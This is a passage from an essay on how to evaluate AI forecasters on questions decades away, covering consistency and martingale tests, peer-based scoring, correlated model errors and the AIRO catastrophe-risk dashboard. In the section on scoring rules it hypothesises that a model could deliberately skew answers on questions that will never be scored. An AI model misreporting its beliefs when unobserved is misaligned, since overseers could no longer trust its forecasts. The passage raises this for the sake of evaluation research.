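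He adds that some experts see no anomaly here. One argument for their view is that a single surprise can cause many misses. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But rapid general progress in language models could produce all of them together, so the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. Even a good forecaster will sometimes give 2.3% to an event that happens. The four outcomes favour the specialists over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 if they are counted as independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if they are counted as one surprise.

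Todd's account of his own errors also fits this argument. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. That was reasonable, but the faster trend continued, so several of his forecasts were too low.

The argument is less convincing for a series of errors over several years. A forecaster who learns from each surprise should be about as likely to overestimate as to underestimate the next time. Forecasts made in 2022, 2024, 2025 and the summer of 2026 all underestimated progress in AI capabilities, which suggests that forecasters adjusted too little. Their forecasts about the consequences of AI were more accurate. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd finds that they were right. The problem therefore seems specific to AI capabilities and revenue, and a forecaster's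 good record on elections or wars gives little assurance about those.

### AI forecasters at longer horizons and on other subjects

On the Prophet Arena benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that several language models forecast better than market prices well before resolution, but markets overtook them as the event approached because traders absorbed breaking news faster. Comparing models with the market at the same lead time avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. However, the benchmark measures lead times in units as short as three hours, so the result provides little evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

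*Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) compares language models with Forma, a model built to forecast company accounts, at horizons of up to five years. It scores them by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain.

| Horizon | Best language model (Claude Opus 4.8) | Forma |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 32.5% | 38.0% |
| Twenty quarters | 7.8% | 23.7% |

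Both got worse at long range, as expected on a harder task, but the language model lost about three-quarters of its explanatory power and Forma lost less than 40%. Claude did not exist five years before the test, so its long-range forecasts must have covered periods that were already over, and any outcomes it had seen in training would have made it look better than it was. This is one narrow task, but it shows that a small gap in performance at short range can become a large one at long range.

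Models also become less accurate as the world changes after their training. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle, on which accuracy over four years fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Letting the models look up recent information reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Forecasts about 2050 involve a similar gap between the available information and the events being predicted, and models can't look up what will happen in the years between.

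Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that even at short range, models' accuracy varied widely with the topic and form of the question. Giving models news articles made them more accurate on some topics and less accurate on others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or recent events, or did not keep to the question's definition of a term. An average score over many topics can therefore hide topics on which a forecaster does badly.

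The lack of a market price may matter too. Dominus found that most ForecastBench entries did worse than the market price they were shown, and many long-range or unusual questions have no such price to start from.

### Conditional questions

Long-range forecasts often depend on chains of conditional forecasts. A forecaster might have to judge whether a technology will work, whether companies will adopt it if it does, and whether governments will permit it if they do. Small errors compound. If five steps each have a true probability of 0.8 given the ones before, the chance of all five is 0.33, but a forecaster who gives each step 0.9 will put it at 0.59.

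Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year before his November 2026 article and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. One possible mistake is to give the probability that two events both happen instead of the probability that one happens if the other does. For example, if a party has a 30% chance of winning an election and a crash has a 20% chance of following its victory, the right answer is 20%, but the chance of both is only 6%.

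Newer systems may do better, but Alexander gives no scores for them. The experts he spoke to expected gradual progress and thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters on conditional questions. They would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person, and were preparing a benchmark to find out. In *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute already asks models how catastrophic risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. A model's good record on ordinary questions is not enough to validate its answers to these conditional questions.

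### Why skill may not carry over

Knowledge of one subject may be of little use in another. Superforecasters made their reputation in geopolitics and did poorly on AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows the reverse. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), it was largely right about chatbots, AI agents and the size of training runs, but its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Nardo argues that extending a steady trend works well for AI capabilities but is often impossible or misleading in politics. An AI forecaster with a good record in many fields is less likely to have this problem, but someone still has to check whether the new question resembles those in any of these fields.

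Events without precedent also lack base rates, one of the main tools of short-range forecasting. The 25 years without nuclear war after 1997 are weak evidence of how dangerous those years were. If the risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of no war in that time. A forecaster who gave war a low probability would have scored well whether that judgment was sound or lucky.

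Slow feedback makes errors hard to correct. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives this as one reason why forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, along with the difficulty of finding near-term events that stand in for long-run ones. Developers of AI systems can also apply a correction developed on short-range questions to others where it does harm. The AIA Forecaster's final adjustment away from 0.5, for example, would turn a 10% forecast of a distant catastrophe into one of 2.2%, and there would be no outcome for decades to check the change against. By then the developers will have replaced the model many times, so its long-range record will describe a system that nobody uses.

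Forecasts can change the events they describe, and a distant deadline gives people more time to react. Suppose a country has a 40% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons if nobody raises the alarm, and every percentage point in a published forecast prompts diplomacy that lowers the chance by half a point. A published forecast of 40% would reduce the chance to 20%, making the forecast too high. Only a forecast of about 27% would be correct after publication. Warnings could also raise the risk, for example if neighbouring countries responded with weapons programmes of their own. A record on outcomes that forecasts barely affect, such as next month's inflation figure, does not test whether a forecaster can allow for such reactions.

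Finally, a forecaster may answer differently when no score will follow. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only if someone eventually applies it. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that the long-range answers in the 2022 tournament read more like opinion polls than predictions. Developers can train an AI forecaster on outcomes only for questions that have resolved. On other questions, it may fall back on habits from the rest of its training, such as repeating common opinion or avoiding alarming answers. A model with aims of its own could also deliberately skew its answers. Both are possible because questions usually state their deadlines, so a model can tell whether a question is due in 2027 or 2100. This is still a hypothesis about AI forecasters, but a good score on questions due in 2027 would not be evidence against it.

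## Indirect checks for questions without an outcome

When a question will not resolve for decades, a tester can compare the forecast with the forecaster's other answers, its later revisions, or its peers' forecasts. Each comparison is evidence of accuracy only if some assumption holds.

### Consistency checks on questions about 2028

Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on questions whose answers most forecasters cannot yet look up. GPT-4o wrote the 900 underlying questions, all due to resolve by the end of 2028, from sample questions and topic tags such as "Brazil" and "NBA". The team scores these checks with the same arbitrage measure as its short-range ones. It argues that such checks are most useful where no suitable record exists. Before 2020, for example, a tester would have found few past questions about pandemics.

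Using the checks to predict accuracy on long-range questions assumes that coherence and accuracy are correlated on those questions too. The team measured the correlation between coherence and Brier scores on questions that resolved between May and August 2024, and it calls the extension to longer horizons a hypothesis. The correlation could weaken because evidence about distant events is scarce, so a capable model may not be much more accurate than a weaker one, even if its answers are much more consistent.

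Testers can check this assumption by saving enough forecasts now and, once the questions resolve, comparing each model's Brier score with the violations it showed years before. They would need many more models than the 14 forecasters behind the original correlation of 0.62. With 50 forecasters, the 95% interval around a correlation of that size would run from about 0.41 to 0.77. A strong correlation would support using the checks on forecasts a few years ahead, though not necessarily on forecasts for 2100.

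### How a coherent forecast can move

Coherence also limits how a forecaster may revise its probabilities. If it expects to give an event a higher probability next year, it should raise the probability today. Its current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it might hold later, weighted by how likely it considers each one. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.30 probability that a country will build a nuclear power station by 2050. It also gives each of two parties an even chance of winning next year's election, and it would move its forecast to 0.50 if the first party won and 0.20 if the second did. Those two forecasts average 0.35, so 0.30 is too low given the forecaster's other beliefs. A bettor could buy a contract from the forecaster for $0.30 that pays $1 if the station is built, then sell it back after the election, gaining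 $0.20 if the first party won or losing $0.10 if the second did. By also betting $0.15 at even odds on the second party, the bettor would make $0.05 whichever party won.

A tester can look for this contradiction before the election by asking for the conditional forecasts, as in the expected evidence check. After the election, the tester can also check whether the forecaster revises its probability as it said it would.

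A coherent forecast can fall year after year. If a volcano has a 1% chance of erupting each year, the chance of an eruption within 25 years is 22.2%. After a quiet year, 24 years remain and the chance is 21.4%. There is a 99% chance that the forecast falls to 21.4% and a 1% chance that the volcano erupts and the forecast rises to 100%, so the weighted average is still 22.2%. Testers therefore have to average the changes in forecasts over many questions, including those where the event happened.

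### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test of how much a forecaster changes its mind. They measure the movement between one forecast p and the next forecast p′ as (p′ − p)², and the uncertainty of a forecast as p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5. For a coherent forecaster,

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty.

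Because the forecaster expects p′ to equal p on average, the expected value of (p′ − p)² is the expected value of p′² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty, from p(1 − p) to p′(1 − p′), is the same.

In their example, a forecaster watches two tosses of a fair coin and gives the probability that both will be heads. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16 and ends at zero.

| Tosses | Forecasts | Total movement |
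|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16, as the rule requires.

The rule applies over any period, so it can be checked even if the question has not resolved. A forecaster that starts at 0.5 can reduce its uncertainty by at most 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin show that if it is coherent, its total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69. Each swing between 0.3 and 0.7 adds 0.16 to that total, so 17 swings would be enough to reject coherence on a single question. Smaller violations can be detected only by averaging over many forecasts.

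More than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices for sporting events on a large betting exchange came close to satisfying the rule that movement should, on average, equal the fall in uncertainty.

A forecaster that always answers 0.5 also passes this test. The test also misses some kinds of drift. When a forecast moves from p to p′, the excess movement is (2p − 1)(p − p′), which is positive when the forecast moves back towards 0.5. It is zero whenever p is 0.5, so a forecaster that went from 0.50 to 0.75 on every question would pass, even though the move is predictable.

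### Do language models drift predictably?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's first opinion predicts how its opinion will change as it reasons. Across many questions, they fit the line

change in probability = M × first probability + constant.

A coherent forecaster should have an M of about zero. Suppose a model starts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions and ends at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. Its M is 0.17 because it moves further in the direction it already leaned, a pattern that He et al. call belief entrenchment. A negative M means that high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

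The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, disputed opinions and decisions about academic papers. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the probability at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions and 0.103 on disputed opinions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, no value of M differed significantly from zero.

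On forecasting questions, setups with an M further from zero had worse Brier scores. This makes M useful, but a predictable change can also improve a forecast. For example, the AIA Forecaster improves its forecasts with a final adjustment away from 0.5, which has a positive M. A positive M means that the first and last answers are inconsistent, but it doesn't indicate which is worse.

Random variation in a model's answers can also distort these tests. Suppose a model's underlying probability stays at 0.5, but its stated answers vary between 0.4 and 0.6. The next answer will usually be lower after 0.6 and higher after 0.4, so M will be negative and the movement will look excessive. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, confirmed this by adding noise to the answers of a simulated forecaster that updated perfectly. The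 standard method gave an M of −0.035. Their corrected method, which uses the answer before last to separate the underlying probability from noise, gave 0.002. Independent noise pushes M downwards, so it cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

Akke and colleagues then applied the corrected tests to five leading models that chose batches of experiments in problems such as protein design. As results came in from each batch, the models' estimates of which candidates were best shifted too much, especially after the first results. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) also finds overreaction in a model that forecast the next values of artificial data series. The overreaction was strongest when the effects of each shock faded quickly.

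Small models seem to react too little to news about real events. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) paired Metaculus questions with news headlines to make 1,613 tests. They compared the change in each model's probability with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period. The models, which had up to eight billion parameters, often moved in the right direction but not far enough. The comparison may explain part of the shortfall, because each model saw one news item while the crowd could read everything published since the question opened.

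Across these results, models strengthened their opinions by reasoning without new evidence, overreacted to experimental data and underreacted to headlines. This pattern does not point to one general bias that developers could correct. Greater capability may help, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely. But stable opinions need not be accurate. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled, although it had received no new information about the question.

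### Predicting other forecasters

Another approach replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, the best strategy is to look for it too.

The method can also reward laziness. In one of their examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. A quick search suggests 100 million and careful modelling suggests 500 million. They win if they all do the modelling, but also if they all do the quick search or all write 0. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same number, they can win only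 by doing it too.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 people in June 2021. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy did not matter. The table shows median errors on a standardised scale.

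| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error over the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two prize groups did not differ significantly on central forecasts (p = 0.40). The group with prizes for accuracy did slightly better on the full range (p = 0.03), and both groups beat the control group on both measures. The experiment shows that people will work about as hard to match a good panel as to match the facts. All the questions resolved within four weeks, a period over which superforecasters are known to be accurate, so the experiment does not show whether a panel is worth matching on questions about 2100.

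In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies or policy combinations would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. They had to imagine the government introducing each policy immediately, so that their answers would be causal estimates and not ordinary conditional forecasts. The teams' answers converged, but nobody can observe the true effects to score them.

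Scores based on peers could also save time on questions that do resolve. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* notes that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck and suggests that comparing people with other forecasters could identify the skilled ones sooner.

### Truth serum and self-resolving markets

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. If 40% answer yes when everyone predicted 25%, a yes answer scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and a no answer scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the other respondents' answers.

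The method rewards honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will then expect yes to be more popular than other people predict. The proof assumes many respondents who share the same prior probabilities and update rationally. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest, but honest answers can still be wrong.

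Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that pays people according to its own last forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If the last forecast is r, someone who moved the probability from p to q receives

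r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A forecaster who moves the forecast from 0.40 to 0.60 earns 0.16 if the market ends at 0.70 and loses 0.16 if it ends at 0.30. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because too little information would arrive after them to judge their answers.

The last forecaster stands in for the truth because that person has seen everyone else's forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. They assume that forecasters are rational and share a common prior, and that each person's private evidence is independent of everyone else's given the true answer. Their paper is theoretical, and they describe the experimental evidence on related methods as limited and mixed.

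Paying people by the final price of an ordinary market is harder to justify. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers paid traders by the final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments, so the market's accuracy does not show that paying by final price works. The review compares a market that everyone knows will settle on its own price to a financial bubble.

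### Copies that agree and are wrong

Agreement is much weaker evidence when the forecasters are copies of one model, or models trained on similar data. If two teams of copies both give 0.05 to an event whose correct probability is 0.30, both get the best possible score under reciprocal scoring. The truth serum fails differently, because the first score is ln(1/1) = 0 when every copy answers yes and predicts that all the others will, and it would also be 0 if they all answered no and predicted no.

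Karger and colleagues rely on large teams to bring rare information into the forecasts. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If 50 copies of a model run the same searches, that chance may stay near 90%. The researchers suggest keeping team members anonymous so that friends cannot coordinate, but copies of a model can give matching answers without communicating.

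Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not show which one.

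Adding more forecasters does little to remove a shared error. If each forecaster's errors have the same variance and any two have correlation c, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

c + (1 − c)/n

times that of a single forecast. With independent errors, averaging 100 forecasts removes 99% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.75, it removes about 25%, and no number of extra copies would remove more.

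Shared evidence can also distort a self-resolving market. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.50 and a model reads an article that is three times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. The model correctly moves the forecast to 0.75. If a second copy reads the same article and treats it as new evidence, it moves the forecast to 0.90, and a third moves it to 0.96. If the market closes there, it rewards the earlier copies for moving toward the closing forecast, although all three moves were based on the same article.

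Disagreement still shows that at least one forecaster is wrong. For agreement to be evidence of accuracy, testers need forecasters that would probably make different mistakes, such as people and models from several developers, each gathering evidence separately.

### Earlier events on the path to a distant one

Some events that resolve soon provide evidence about distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute arranges such events in conditional trees, where each branch gives the probability of the distant event if an earlier event happens or does not.

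Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.10 probability that fusion will supply half the world's electricity by 2100 and a 0.20 probability that a fusion plant will sell power for a full year before 2035. It would raise its long-range forecast to 0.30 if a plant did so and lower it to 0.05 if not. The expected squared change in the forecast is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.010. A funding bill with an even chance of passing would move the forecast to only 0.11 or 0.09, an expected squared change of 0.0001. By this measure, the question about the plant is 100 times as informative as the question about the bill.

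In work on AI risk, the institute built trees from interviews with experts. Superforecasters judged these questions much more informative than popular ones on forecasting platforms. They based that judgment on their own conditional forecasts, so it depends on how well they understand the early events' effect on the later one. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other people's judgments of which questions are informative.

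In 2035, testers could score the forecast about the plant and check whether the long-range forecast moved to 0.30 or 0.05 as promised, but they still could not score the 0.30 itself. Two forecasters who both expected the plant might disagree completely about whether fusion would ever become cheap. A tree lets a track record cover part of a long-range forecast, but its links are conditional forecasts, on which AI forecasters have been relatively weak.

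### Replayable worlds

In a simulated world, testers can see how else events could have turned out. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study AI forecasts. Testers can save a game, play on from the same position many times and see how often each outcome occurs. If war breaks out in 300 of 1,000 replays, its probability from that position is about 0.30, with a standard error of 0.014. Testers can compare a forecast with this probability rather than with a single outcome. Rare events need far more replays, since an event with a probability of one in 1,000 would happen only about once in 1,000 games.

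Testers can also load the game, change one thing and measure the effect. Suppose war follows in 20% of 1,000 replays where they impose a treaty and in 30% of 1,000 replays where they ban it. The treaty then lowers the chance of war by about 10 percentage points. When players choose whether to sign, war might still be more common after a treaty, because players sign treaties when they feel threatened. A forecaster that understands this difference should answer differently when asked about games in which players happen to sign a treaty and when asked about the effect of imposing one.

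This gives researchers a way to test causal forecasts, which they cannot score in the real world. Experts told Alexander that an AI forecaster could build a causal forecast from many conditional forecasts by changing one factor and holding the others fixed. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but feasible for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

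The Freeciv results will apply to the real world only if the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting are similar in the game and in reality. Alexander expects the real world to be harder to forecast, but sees no obvious reason why those gaps should differ. They might differ because the game has fixed, published rules, which a model may have learned in training. The model could then work out the effect of a treaty from the rules, while the effect of a real treaty depends on causes that nobody has written down.

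## AI forecasts of catastrophe

Planners often need to know whether the chance of a disaster is nearer to 1% or 0.1%, but it takes a long track record to tell the two apart. If 100 independent questions all resolve as no, the probability of that result is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366 if each event had a 1% chance and 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905 if each had a 0.1% chance, so it favours the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. After 300 questions without an event, the ratio is about 15 to 1. A single event would shift the odds tenfold towards the higher figure, which cancels the evidence from about 250 questions that resolved as no.

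The Brier score barely penalises a forecaster for overstating a rare risk tenfold. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% adds only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the expected score, less than the 0.0001 added by a forecast of 51% for a fair coin. The logarithmic score penalises the tenfold error about 34 times as heavily as the coin error, so it suits rare events better. The tenfold error can be very costly for someone acting on the forecast. A town that would lose $500 million in a flood could justify spending up to $5 million a year to prevent one if the annual risk is 1%, but only $500,000 if it is 0.1%.

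Testers could collect many rare-event questions, but these ratios hold only if the questions are independent. Asking whether each of 100 countries will suffer a nuclear attack next year is close to asking a single question, since one war could settle many of the answers. For global catastrophes, there is roughly one test a year. If the true risk were 0.04% a year, it would take about 830 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour that figure over 0.4% by 20 to 1. No track record can form for human extinction, because nobody would survive to score the forecast of it.

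### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that combines four language models' forecasts of catastrophic events. At its launch in September, the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute picks the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with only one from each model family. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

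AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares AIRO's forecasts from 10 September 2026 with the median answers that experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave to similar questions in May and June.

| Horizon | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
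| 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 three times as high as the experts did, though the two groups did not answer exactly the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the panel about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

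The institute's main argument for taking the models seriously is that AI systems have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. It considers this only some reason to think AI may now forecast as well as anyone, and describes automated forecasts as a supplement to human ones.

However, other systems earned that record. The ForecastBench result rests mainly on a specialised forecaster from Cassi AI, while AIRO uses general models with its own research software. This may be a minor problem, since Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised ones. The difference in horizon is more serious, because ForecastBench adds systems to its rankings based on a few weeks of outcomes, whereas AIRO's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are for about 24 and 74 years ahead.

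Superforecasters are also a doubtful standard on this subject. Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. In the 2022 tournament, their estimates of existential risk differed from specialists' by roughly a factor of ten. If an AI system matches superforecasters on elections and share prices, we still can't tell from that which group's estimates were closer to the truth.

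### Coherence checks on the published figures

AIRO's headline numbers pass the simplest coherence checks. The estimated risk rises with the time horizon, as it must, and the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe never exceeds that of a catastrophe from all causes combined.

A more thorough check converts the cumulative figures into yearly risks. According to AIRO, the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe is 99.53% through 2030 and 94% through 2050. The chance of avoiding one in the 20 years between is therefore 0.94/0.9953 = 0.944, which corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 0.29%. The table gives the same calculation for the other periods. Its last column is the difference between the previous two and approximates the yearly risk from causes other than AI.

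| Period | AI catastrophe, per year | Any catastrophe, per year | Other causes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.39% | 0.10% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.24% | 0.10% |

The AI column makes sense if AI becomes more dangerous as it grows more capable, and if people who reach 2050 safely have probably learned to control it. The last column is harder to explain. It implies that pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers will be about six times as likely to cause a catastrophe in 2028 as in the coming year, and will then become less dangerous. This pattern is consistent with the rules of probability. Part of the jump may come from the definition of a catastrophe, because a disaster that began in the next few months might take longer than a year to kill a tenth of humanity. The models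 may also answer questions about the next 12 months differently from questions about 2030, for example by giving a token small number.

AIRO also examines how forecast risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the best score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk assuming the score reaches the 75th percentile of that forecast. Under this assumption, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. In a coherent set of forecasts, lower risk in slower futures must balance the higher risk in faster ones. If the risk were 1.42 times the overall figure throughout the faster half of futures, it would have to be 0.58 times that figure in the slower half.

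The experts' forecasts allow a similar check, because the experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The last column shows how likely rapid progress would have to be for the weighted average of the two conditional forecasts to equal the overall forecast.

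| Horizon | Risk under slow progress | Risk under rapid progress | Overall risk | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

Both scenarios describe the state of AI in 2030, so if they covered every possible future, all three numbers in the last column would be the same. The first two are close, but the third differs from them. This mismatch is not a contradiction, because progress could fall between the two scenarios and the figures are medians of many people's answers.

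Based on this table, someone who was certain of rapid progress and accepted the experts' conditional forecast would put the risk by 2050 at 5%, still below AIRO's 6%. Faster expected progress alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the models' higher figure. The models apparently also assign more risk to a given level of AI than the experts do.

Weekly updates will eventually make it possible to test how the forecasts move. A forecast of 6% has an uncertainty of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056, and a coherent forecaster's squared changes should add up to no more than that on average, however long the wait. A headline figure that moved up or down by one percentage point every week would reach that limit in just under 11 years. Testers would have to separate changes in the models' forecasts from changes in which models are included, because the institute selects the models by their current scores. Suppose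 the four forecasts were 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, with a median of 6%. If a new model at 7.2% replaced the lowest one, the median would rise to 7.1% without any news about the risk.

### Coherent models that disagree

For 2050, the four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median was about 6%, and since that is the average of the middle two forecasts, both must lie between roughly 4.5% and 7.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier.

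All of these models could be perfectly coherent. Opus 5 could accompany its 1.5% with a lower probability for 2030, a higher one for 2100 and consistent conditional forecasts, and GPT-6 Astra could do the same with its 7.5%. Both would then pass every consistency check, even though one forecast is five times the other.

If 2050 passes without an AI catastrophe, even that outcome will be only weak evidence about which model forecasts better. It will favour Opus 5 over GPT-6 Astra by 0.985/0.925, or about 1.06 to 1. A catastrophe would favour GPT-6 Astra by 5 to 1.

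The models' partial agreement is weak evidence, since all four come from two companies and probably share some mistakes.

### Medians can break the rules

Combining coherent forecasts can create a contradiction that none of them contains. In this example, three forecasters sort what could happen in the rest of the century into three possibilities.

| | No catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Other catastrophe | Sum |
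|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Second forecaster | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Third forecaster | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The medians sum to 0.90, so at those prices someone could buy a one-dollar contract on each possibility for 90 cents in total and be sure of collecting a dollar. The medians for the two kinds of catastrophe also understate the danger, since they add up to only 0.05 while the median chance of some catastrophe is 0.15. The first two forecasters both expect substantial danger, but from different sources, so taking a separate median for each source discards both high estimates.

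Means avoid this problem because if each forecaster's probabilities sum to 1, their means do too. Means can still break the rule for conditional forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.2 to A, 0.9 to B given A, and 0.18 to both, while another gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08. Each is coherent, but their means are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.13, and coherence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both. Means are also sensitive to a single extreme answer. If one of AIRO's four models gave a risk of 90%, the mean would rise sharply and the median would hardly move, which is a good practical reason to publish the median.

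If every model gives an AI catastrophe a lower probability than a catastrophe from any cause, the medians will have the same order. But the medians can also have that order when one of the models contradicts itself. For example, three models might give 2%, 4% and 9% to an AI catastrophe and 3%, 6% and 7% to any catastrophe. The medians, 4% and 6%, are in the right order even though the third model's forecasts are not. The odd pattern in AIRO's yearly risks could come from the models' own forecasts or from taking medians. Anyone checking AIRO for coherence should therefore use each model's separate forecasts, which the institute also reports.

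The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of total risk that each expert on its panel attributed to AI, then took the median of those shares. The median was about two-thirds if AI progresses rapidly and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly.

### What counts as a catastrophe

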